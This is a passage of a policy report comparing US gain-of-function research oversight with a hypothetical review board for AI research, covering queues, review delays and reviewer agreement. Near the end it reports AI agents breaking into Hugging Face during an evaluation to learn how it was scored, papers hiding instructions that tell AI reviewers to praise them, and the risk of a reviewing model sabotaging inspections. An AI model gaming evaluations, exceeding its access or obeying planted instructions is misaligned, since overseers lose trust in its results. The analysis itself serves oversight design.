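The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, more than three years after the board began its work. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The core of the order's definition, which the University of Maine reproduces for its staff, is research that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The order limited this to work with significant consequences for society and listed seven outcomes, including resistance to useful drugs. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that month that even experts who favored tighter rules found the wording vague and broad enough to stop low-risk studies with large potential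 benefits.

In June 2025 NIH (2025) told its researchers that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not. NIH called this assessment inappropriate in a statement that appears in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, and said that Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The staff had been doing roughly what a review board does, which is to separate the risky projects from those that merely match a description. Under the order, the projects they had removed were to be paused too.

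NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and Memoli flagged another 172 in a letter to the White House. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards, many of them basic studies of the bacterium. Tuberculosis researchers often work with drug-resistant strains because resistance is one of the main obstacles to treating the disease, so a definition that includes drug resistance can easily cover their work. In a letter published by ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, forty organizations protested that the suspensions were slowing the development of treatments and diagnostic tests.

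The 120 days ran out in early September. Reason (2025) reported later that month that there was still no new policy. The policy came out on July 20, 2026, after 441 days.

### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) now divides the work into research it will not fund and research it will fund only after review. It refuses money for any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

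- increasing the harm a biological agent does
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research that "could potentially" have such a result may go ahead after review. The phrase covers results that experts think have a "non-trivial likelihood" and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The ban starts at a "substantial risk", and neither threshold has a number.

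Every applicant for federal life science funding must state in writing whether the proposal falls into one of these groups. If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five experts analyze its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The file then goes to a new national body of officials and outside specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The body is supposed to send the funding agency its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the file, "to the extent practicable", and the project waits if the review takes longer. Agency heads can ask the body to finish its review within 30 days in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security.

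The risk plan is meant to change the experiment so that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place. Under the policy's definitions, it is also not a plan for allowing "potential" dangerous research. But that is the research the national body can clear, so a reviewer who took the definition literally would have nothing to approve.

Enforcement is tougher than before. The national body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is outside the policy. Researchers who unexpectedly get a result that may be prohibited must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognize or report such a result can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life science funding for up to five years. Penalizing the failure to recognize these results gives researchers a reason to report doubtful cases, but also to avoid subjects where surprises are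 likely.

The government said in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy replaced several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard". But Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could implement it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". In September, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposed defined criteria that human experts and AI reviewers could both apply, which suggests that the policy's standard was not already clear.

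The national body was due within 90 days of the policy and the agencies' guidance within 120, which put the start in mid-November. Projects that NIH had flagged in 2025 also had to wait for NIH's own rules. In September 2026, more than a year after the suspensions began, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the projects as paused.

In August 2026, NIH also proposed replacing its oldest rules, the recombinant DNA guidelines, with a policy for all biohazards. The policy would extend the rules to natural disease agents, toxins and prions, whether or not anyone has altered their genes, in the laboratories of institutions NIH funds (NIH, 2026). NIH also wants to remove "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

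### Was review too weak or too strict?

People who think review was too weak start with the number of cases, since three proposals in almost five years looks low for a country that funds so much work on viruses. The funding agencies, which had an interest in the research going ahead, decided what to refer under a test that nobody had defined. Privately funded experiments were mostly outside the system. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an NIH committee discussing coronavirus experiments in Wuhan informally and letting them proceed. The group based it on documents it obtained in a lawsuit. In March 2025 members of Congress introduced bills that would take the decision away from the funders by creating an independent board that would have to approve federal money for high-risk life science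 research.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticized this research for years, welcomed the 2026 policy for much the same reasons. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) points out that most of the policy's seven categories had already appeared in the Fink report of 2004, an American study of how biologists might prevent the misuse of their work. On that view, the government took 22 years to act on most of these categories.

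The low count is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The 2017 definition was deliberately narrow because the biosecurity board had advised that only a small subset of experiments needed extra review. Some scientists may also have redesigned or dropped a project to avoid the process, and nobody would have recorded that. In 2025 NIH suspended or flagged roughly 210 awards, but it found them by searching existing grants with a broader definition, and its own staff thought that many did not belong on the list. The 2025 figure therefore doesn't show that the department had missed 200 dangerous projects.

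The argument that review obstructed useful work rests on the pauses. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) says the government should pay for safer facilities and better training. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, as saying this would be better than "taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". When the new policy came out, ASM (2026) warned that shutting down the categories of research it covers would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

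How much harm the pauses did depends on how useful the research was, and experts disagree about that too. Seven of the eight specialists GAO interviewed said that risky gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Those who said yes argued, for instance, that it had let scientists grow SARS-CoV-2 quickly to test whether a vaccine worked. One skeptic said that developers make vaccines against diseases found in nature, and that a mutation discovered in a laboratory may never occur outside it.

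The harms are also hard to count. The literature that GAO examined identified no accident or outbreak that had definitely come from this research. COVID-19 may be an exception. One of the eight experts was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but natural explanations were also plausible. If the first expert is right, a single false approval, or a project that nobody reviewed, killed millions of people and outweighs everything else in this history. If the virus came from an animal market, there may have been no serious false approval in half a century. An argument about how strict the board should be can't get far until we know which happened.

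Both complaints can be true, because they mostly concern different years. The system reviewed very little from 2017 to 2022 and stopped a great deal in 2014 and 2025. Both outcomes resulted from the definition that decided which projects reached reviewers, and from the government's habit of suspending work while it rewrote that definition, rather than from reviewers' verdicts on individual proposals. During the 38 months of the first pause and the 441 days before the 2026 policy, researchers had either no board to apply to or none that could clear them under settled rules. AI research would face the same risk of suspension whenever a surprise made a new board's rules look outdated, and such surprises are frequent in AI.

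### How much of this applies to AI?

For decades biologists could begin with a list of named agents, such as Ebola virus. Whether a laboratory has a listed agent doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the experiment. But lists miss new agents, as the Boston hybrid showed, and they can include too much. Officials told GAO that listing SARS-CoV-2 itself would have burdened the hospitals and testing laboratories that had to handle it, because the law lets the government waive the requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days. The 2026 policy moved from lists to a general judgement of risk, which covers more but is harder to predict.

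An AI board would have to start by judging research by its possible outcomes, as biology eventually did, because AI research methods have no equivalent of a species name. A team can describe the checklist method as a way to train obedient models, improve reward signals or raise test scores. The closest substitute for a list of species is a compute threshold, which an inspector can measure but which is a poor guide to the experiment's purpose. Lists of dangerous traits, such as the six in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, resemble biology's list of seven outcomes and share its main weakness, which is that researchers often don't learn whether a trait is present until they have done the work.

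Work on the most dangerous pathogens needs special rooms, trained staff and live material, all of which reviewers can inspect. Reviewers can also approve an experiment on condition that it takes place in a more secure laboratory. Computers have not removed this advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis, the step that turns a sequence on a screen into a molecule, as a critical control point. It also cites a randomized study of 153 people in which access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Other researchers think that such studies understate the risk.

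AI research also depends on a physical resource, chips, but this is a much looser bottleneck because many new methods start on a single server. A board that inspected large clusters, much as officials inspect high-security laboratories, would see the later experiments but miss many of the ideas behind them. Biology's own rules give reason to suspect that review is poorly suited to computational work. The United States Government policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once somebody plans to make the agent. An AI system may have no equivalent later step, because the trained model is already what people worry about.

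Almost all of this oversight worked through grants. Because NIH funded the research, it could require approval, suspend a project or demand a report without a new law. It had less influence when the money came from elsewhere, as the Boston dispute showed. The 2026 policy reaches a little further. Universities with federal life science grants must check all their research in the field and report risky privately funded projects once a year. Institutions with no federal money may find it harder to get any later if they ignore the rules. But the government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

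Private companies pay for most frontier AI research. A university that loses its NIH grants may have to close laboratories, but an AI company would lose little by giving up its federal research money. Government contracts and access to public computing centers would give officials some influence, though probably not enough to stop a project the company thought valuable. An AI board would therefore need statutory power from the beginning, which no such board in American biology has had. Its task would be easier in one respect, because NIH deals with thousands of laboratories at universities and hospitals, while the most advanced AI systems come from a few companies that already keep detailed records of what their machines do.

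One AI research team can easily try more variations on a training method in a week than NIH referred projects to the department in five years. Even in biology, the caseload grows quickly when the definition of dangerous research is broadened. To decide on the roughly 210 awards from 2025 within a year, the new national body would have to handle about four a week, and those are only one agency's existing projects.

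The recombinant DNA committee avoided this problem by exempting whole classes of work. It could do so because one finding, that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, applied to thousands of experiments and remained true. An AI board would certainly want to do the same, and could exempt small models, narrow applications or methods that many laboratories already use. But AI models become more capable every few months, so evidence about AI methods goes out of date. A technique that proved harmless in a hundred small models may behave differently in a much larger one. Exemptions would need expiry dates, and each renewal would bring back part of the caseload that the exemptions had removed.

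Fouchier and Kawaoka's papers showed which mutations mattered, but a reader still needed a flu laboratory, the skill to alter viruses and months of work to use that information. These requirements gave governments time to react, which is one reason the board could accept full publication.

In AI the gap is often much smaller. A competent programmer with suitable chips can try a published training method the same day, and a copy of a finished model works as well as the original. Some biology software already poses the same problem. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. The survey assessed the leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The makers of one leading model, Evo 2, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. Other researchers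 then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Once a model is public, no board can attach new conditions to the copies, so an AI board would have to decide before release. For a method simple enough to explain in a conversation, it would have to decide before the researchers told anyone outside the company.

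## How long would expert review take, and can the delay be reduced?

A proposal's waiting time depends more on how busy the reviewers are than on how long they take to read it. A board that needs only half a day per proposal can still keep applicants waiting for months if its reviewers have very little time available. Ethics committees, drug regulators and nuclear regulators have all had this problem and have tried most of the obvious remedies.

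### Why waiting times rise so steeply

The simplest model of a queue assumes that applications arrive at random, that the board handles them one at a time in order, and that the length of a review varies randomly. If *λ* applications arrive each week and the board can finish *μ*, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

The table applies this to a board that can finish 10 reviews a week.

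| Applications per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of proposals at the board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

In every row, the review itself takes a tenth of a week on average, and the rest of the time to a decision is spent waiting. From the top row to the bottom row, applications rise by about a quarter and the time to a decision becomes 20 times as long.

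A board working near capacity takes a long time to recover from a surge in applications. Suppose a board can review 10 proposals a week, and ten extra proposals arrive after a big conference. If it normally receives 8 a week, it has two free places a week and clears the surge in about five weeks. If it normally receives 9.9, it has one free place every ten weeks and would need almost two years, and other surges would arrive in the meantime. Quiet weeks don't make up for busy ones, because the board can't review proposals before they arrive. Above 10 applications a week, the average wait never stabilises. At 11 a week, the backlog grows by one proposal every week, and after two years a new applicant waits more than ten weeks.

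A real board would have several reviewers working in parallel, which changes the formula, but waiting times would still rise steeply near full capacity. To keep waits short, the board needs reviewers who are idle some of the time, which a budget office is likely to regard as waste. The board also can't control how many people apply. If it starts with 8 applications a week and the number grows by 5% a month, it will be over capacity within five months.

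### Ethics committees, drugs and reactors

Ethics committees resemble an AI research board more closely than most regulators do, because they judge a plan before anyone carries it out. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) examined 443 ordinary medical studies that Dutch committees decided in 2019. The median time from complete submission to decision was 98 days. The committees themselves took a median of 50 days, and applicants' replies took up much of the rest. The committees refused none of the 443 studies. In the first months of the pandemic they put COVID-19 studies on a fast track, and the median for 28 of those fell to 10.5 days.

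British committees look quicker, partly because their official times exclude the time applicants spend revising their proposals. They have 60 days to decide, and the committees studied in *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016) took about 33 on average. In 2015 the committees required revisions from 71% of the applications that went to a full meeting, then approved virtually all of the revised versions. With revision time included, an applicant could easily wait three months when the official time is one month.

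Approval times also depend heavily on which committee reviews the application. *Ethics review as a component of institutional approval* reports that approval of a single study took from 4 to 443 days across 16 Canadian boards. In *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, half of the countries approved the project within a month, but six took more than half a year. Hungary took over two years, and by then it was too late to recruit hospitals there. Countries with a central approval process were not significantly faster than the rest.

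Drug and nuclear regulators take much longer, though they also have far more to read. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the FDA's median review time was 26.6 months from 1980 until a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees, and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. For nuclear power, *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025) reports that the license for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took three and a half years. Approval of the reactor design had taken nearly nine years, including later amendments. More recently, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed its safety review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of plan, according to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*.

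### What happens to AI in the meantime

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during a six-month wait. The same calculation can be applied to the length of each review above.

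| Review | Typical length | Growth in AI task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch ethics review, COVID-19 fast track | 10.5 days | 1.07-fold |
| British ethics review, excluding applicants' revisions | About 33 days | 1.2-fold |
| Dutch ethics review, ordinary studies | 98 days | 1.9-fold |
| FDA drug review since 2012 | 9.9 months | 6.7-fold |
| NRC safety review of Kemmerer | 18 months | 32-fold |

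These figures are rough. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Ramez Naam is more skeptical, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tidy tasks and that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work show much slower growth. Naam may well be right about messy research work, but even a doubling, far short of a 32-fold change, could make the evidence in an application obsolete.

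METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests how long a serious outside review of an AI company takes. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the evaluators worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. They spent those 11 weeks on one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's understanding of what might slow progress changed several times during the review.

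Published estimates of the speedup changed almost as quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's report. The company gave a figure of 1.7 in a later document, and the figure rose to 1.9 once METR included newer models. A review panel that met in September would have worked from the lowest of these estimates.

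Delays also add up when research proceeds in stages. The team with the checklist method would need one approval for the larger model and another for the company's best one. If each approval took as long as an ordinary Dutch ethics review, the team would wait more than six months, on top of the time for the experiments. By then the company may have replaced its best model, and the first-stage results would describe a system no longer in use.

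### Who would review the proposals?

A board needs people who can tell whether a training method that works on a small model is likely to matter for a large one. Scher cites estimates of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI. The estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable.

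Suppose 20,000 people are qualified to review the research. If nine in ten work for a company under review or own shares in one, 2,000 remain. If one in twenty of those would accept a government job, the board can hire 100 people. These fractions are guesses. If each proposal takes three reviewers two days, 100 reviewers can handle about 83 proposals a week with no time off. If 5,000 company researchers each submitted one proposal every three months, the board would receive about 385 a week.

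Most qualified reviewers work for the AI companies because the companies have the computing power and the money. The companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders struggle to stay current. At the rate of progress METR reports, someone who left a frontier company a year ago last worked with systems that could complete tasks only about a tenth as long as today's systems can.

The independent organizations are tiny by comparison. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?*. It takes no money from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. A government could probably pay for METR's computing, but producing another 30 people with the same experience would be harder.

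Borrowing experts from the companies would give a board more reviewers, but each company would have to show its unpublished work to its rivals' employees. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version of METR's report, saying it could speed up other developers. A company that worries about what competitors might learn from a public report is unlikely to show their employees a full research plan.

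### More staff

The 1992 drug law is the best test of whether paying for reviewers shortens the wait. Approval had been taking an average of about 31 months, and Congress set the fees to pay for roughly 600 more staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. BioCentury's *FDA claims success in speeding up approvals* (1994) quotes the FDA's figure for its overdue backlog, which equaled more than six months of normal applications. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the FDA used the money to increase the number of medical and scientific reviewers by about 77%. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

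The fees probably weren't the only reason approvals got faster. GAO had earlier found that the average approval time fell from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992, when the agency had barely begun hiring. Still, the queue formula suggests that even a modest increase in staff can greatly shorten review times. If 9.9 applications arrive each week, raising the board's capacity from 10 reviews a week to 11 cuts the average time from ten weeks to less than one.

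For standard drugs with a completely new active ingredient, though, the median approval time rose again after 1998, from about 13 months to 20. Congress had set tighter targets in 1997, and GAO found that reviewers had more work and high turnover, and that some may have skipped training to meet the targets.

Critics feared that speed had also made the FDA careless. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. The difference is small and based on few withdrawals, and the FDA denied that it was a real increase.

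Relying on fees creates a risk, because the law that authorizes the FDA's fees expires every five years. BIO (2026), a biotechnology industry association, says the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers in past cycles as the expiry date approached. An AI board funded the same way could lose the staff with the scarcest skills every time Congress was late to renew the law, and AI companies would be eager to hire them.

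The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has lost unusually many employees while trying to work faster, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most experienced staff would "be replaced by interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Such losses would hurt an AI board even more, because it would have fewer experienced people to start with.

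The FDA could also recruit from a large supply of doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians. Many of the people best suited to an AI board, and most willing to join, already work on AI safety. Hiring them would slow some of the safety research the board was supposed to protect.

Some of the nuclear regulator's gains came instead from rearranging the work. Legal, management and advisory-committee reviews had sometimes taken up a third of the schedule because they followed the technical review. According to Finan, running them alongside the technical review, together with other streamlining, cut Kemmerer's planned schedule from 27 months to 19. The commission also moved most of a compulsory hearing onto paper, after an earlier analysis found that such hearings usually delayed a license by about six months and did little good.

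An AI board could also run its legal, security and technical reviews at the same time. It couldn't do this with the stages of an experiment, because it would need the result on the small model to decide about the large one.

The British study tested a cheaper idea by giving six ethics committees an officer to look for problems in applications and discuss them with the researchers before the meeting. Average decision time fell from 33.3 to 32.0 days, while in comparable committees without an officer it rose from 32.6 to 32.9 days, but the difference was not statistically significant. The officer and the applicant never spoke before the meeting in 31% of cases, so the idea may work better than it did in the trial, but it did not save the time its designers had hoped for.

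### Sorting by risk

Most boards try to save time by sending simple cases down a faster route, but in three studies this saved little or no time. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* reports that new studies at one American medical institution took an average of 51 days on the expedited route and 60 days with the full panel. At a committee in Kyrgyzstan before the pandemic, the expedited route was slower, with a median of 15.5 working days against 9.5 for full review (*Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*). *Operational Research to Support Rapid Evidence-Based Responses to Outbreaks* describes 16 COVID-19 studies whose ethics reviews took a median of 50 days. Twelve of the teams used an expedited route, but it didn't shorten the wait.

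Giving some applications priority doesn't increase the number a board can review, so the others wait longer. Take the board that receives 9.5 applications a week and can finish 10. If it gives priority to half of them, and these take as long to review as the rest, they get a decision in about two days on average, while the others wait nearly four weeks. The overall average is still two weeks.

The Dutch fast track was much more successful because the committees gave COVID-19 studies absolute priority. They also set up special subcommittees, met online and accepted incomplete paperwork at first. Some committees said other research waited longer as a result, but the harm was small because the pandemic had already halted much of that research. An AI board couldn't count on other research stopping while it reviewed an urgent case.

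It is also uncertain whether the fast track was as careful. Nineteen of 21 committee representatives thought their reviews were as good as usual, but only 13 said they had been as strict. IJkema and colleagues found no evidence that quality suffered, though they relied mainly on the opinions of the people who had done or received the reviews.

Sorting helps much more when it removes cases from review. If the board exempted a fifth of its 9.5 weekly applications, the average time would fall from two weeks to about three days. Someone still has to decide which cases are safe to exempt, and in AI that is often the hard part of the review. Nuclear regulators have firmer criteria. Under NRC rules published in November 2026, the deadlines for contested hearings depend on which of three tracks a case is on. Applicants may be able to use a simpler track if the agency has already approved their design,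 according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A reactor built to an approved design is much the same as the last one, but applying a training method to a larger model produces a different system.

### Deadlines

A legal deadline puts pressure on a slow board, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. The FDA has had review targets since the 1992 law, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that its decisions piled up just before the deadline and that drugs approved in that rush had more safety problems later. Harvard Magazine reports that, from 1993 to 2004, the FDA's likelihood of approving a drug was 3.4 times higher during the final two months before the deadline than earlier or later in the review. Drugs approved in those two months were about three times as likely as others to leave the market.

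Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline had more problems than those it approved soon after. Deadlines might not be the whole cause, since difficult cases take longer and could also be riskier. But difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the result, because the drugs with fewer problems had been under review for longer. A deadline can therefore lead an AI board to wrongly approve projects instead of delaying them, even if the law never approves a project automatically when the board misses the deadline.

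The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is testing deadlines on a larger scale. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed time limits, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)). The NRC says it has since cut its estimates of review time by about 40% and of staff hours by 35%, while still meeting its safety standards. Reactors take so long to build that nobody will be able to tell for years whether the faster reviews missed something.

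Changing the procedure has also been slow. The order gave the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to rewrite its rules. In September 2026 its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Reactor technology won't have changed much by then, but an AI board that took two years to revise its rules would be writing them for systems no longer in use.

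### Could AI do the reviewing?

Automation is the only one of these remedies that could expand as fast as the research. Scher suggests that AI could screen research plans when companies register them, and could read code, experiment logs and internal documents for signs of forbidden work. It could show inspectors only the relevant findings, which might ease companies' worries about their secrets. Scher does not measure how accurate such a system would be, but names several ways it could fail. The reviewing model might lack the necessary skill, applicants might trick it, or it might sabotage the inspection. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the right check had run every time.

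AI already does some of the clerical work. The NRC's staff use it to look up precedents and compare documents, and the agency has tried an internal tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. This could save more time than one might expect. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study in which 87% of the applications that ethics committees did not approve at first had procedural violations, missing information, mistakes or internal contradictions. A program could find many of these problems before the application is submitted. Applicants in the British trial also thought the ethics officers' help would be most useful at that stage.

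The evidence on scientific judgement comes mostly from academic conferences, which have more papers than good reviewers. At ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, organizers gave AI feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received it revised their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large conference, had an AI system review about 23,000 papers, which took less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy.

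A board should take that result into account, but a conference reviewer judges finished work with reported results, while the board would have to predict what a method will do in an experiment that nobody has run. Its applicants would also have a strong reason to mislead it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. AI applicants may be more resourceful. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

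The strongest models for reviewing proposals would also come from the companies under review. A board that used an Anthropic model to judge Anthropic's proposals would have a conflict of interest, and using a competitor's model would create a different one. An older open model would avoid both conflicts but would be worse at evaluating the newest research.

A cautious board would let AI clear the easy cases and send the rest to people. Suppose 100 proposals arrive each week and the human reviewers can handle 10. If the AI system refers 8% of them, a referred proposal gets a decision in half a week on average. At 9.5% it takes two weeks, and at 11% the backlog grows without limit. The board would therefore be under constant pressure to make the system refer fewer cases. Any dangerous proposal among the 90 or so that the system cleared would go ahead without a human reading it.

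Automation also helps applicants. If AI agents do more of the research and write the proposals, applications could increase as quickly as the board's capacity to read them. Reviews would then be little faster unless the board's reviewers improved more quickly than the applicants' agents.

### Is the delay the point?

People who think AI is advancing too fast may see a slow board as an advantage and welcome the time that capability researchers spend filling in forms. A six-month queue is trivial compared with the decades of delay that the draft treaty allows for. The extra time is valuable if researchers use it to learn how to control more capable systems, or if governments use it to prepare.

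A review queue delays every proposal in it, regardless of risk. A proposal to test whether a model deceives its overseers waits as long as one to make the model more capable, because the wait depends on how many people have applied. For years, the pause in funding for gain-of-function research likewise held up some work that turned out to be acceptable.

Delay may hurt safety research more than capability research. Unless the board also limits large training runs, companies can keep scaling up methods it has already approved while new safety methods wait for permission. Large companies can switch to another project when one is stuck, but a university group with a single experiment and a two-year grant can't. Safety results also go out of date. COVID-19 researchers in the Netherlands needed quick approval because they expected to run out of patients, and a team studying the flaws of a particular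 model has a similar problem when the company is about to replace that model.

A government that wants to slow AI down can openly set a limit on compute or a date before which nobody may train a larger model. Companies could plan for that, safety researchers could carry on, and voters would know what their government had decided. Long expert review makes more sense for a handful of very large experiments, where a mistake might be impossible to undo and a few extra months matter little by comparison. The board would receive so few of these proposals that it could spend months on each without creating a queue.

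## How reliably do experts judge a research proposal in advance?

Spending months reviewing a proposal helps only if experts can tell which proposals are dangerous. Nobody has tested this directly, and a proper test would require letting some researchers do work that reviewers wanted to block. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which separate groups of experts judged the same paper, grant application or study plan, and from newer tests in which experts and AI models tried to predict results.

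### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

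The committees agreed on most papers because both rejected most papers. They agreed much less about which papers to select. The last column of the table shows how many papers both would have selected if each had chosen the same number at random.

| Papers picked out | First committee | Second committee | Both | Both, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 2014 | 43 | 44 | 22 | 11 |
| Accepted, 2021 | 206 | 195 | 99 | 46 |
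| Chosen for a talk or special mention, 2021 | 29 | 25 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| Flagged for ethics review, 2021 | 23 | 22 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

A review board's work is most like the ethics flagging, because both involve finding a few worrying cases among many ordinary ones. The ethics reviewers did better than chance, but a different set would have flagged mostly different papers.

When the organizers of the 2021 experiment asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, they answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

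### Grant applications

Grant reviewers judge research plans, as a government review board would. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications. They found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* explains that each reviewer was consistent about how many weaknesses lowered a score, but that the number varied greatly between reviewers.

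Discussion made NIH grant reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.08 before the meeting to 0.67 after it, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05. Members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels had reached different conclusions. A unanimous vote by an AI board would therefore be weak evidence that another board would have voted the same way.

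NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were ranking proposals that were all fairly good, which is harder than separating good proposals from bad ones. Studies covering the full range of applications have found much better agreement. But the narrow range of quality can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was still low in another experiment, where 412 scientists scored 48 NIH proposals, half of them funded and half not.

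The largest recent study covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from who happened to review them. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several independent reviews helps, because some of their differences cancel out. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

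*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

At the Research Council of Norway, where *r* was 0.23, three reviewers would give a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good, would take 11 reviewers. If the 100-person AI board imagined earlier used 11 reviewers per proposal instead of three, it could review about 23 proposals a week instead of about 83.

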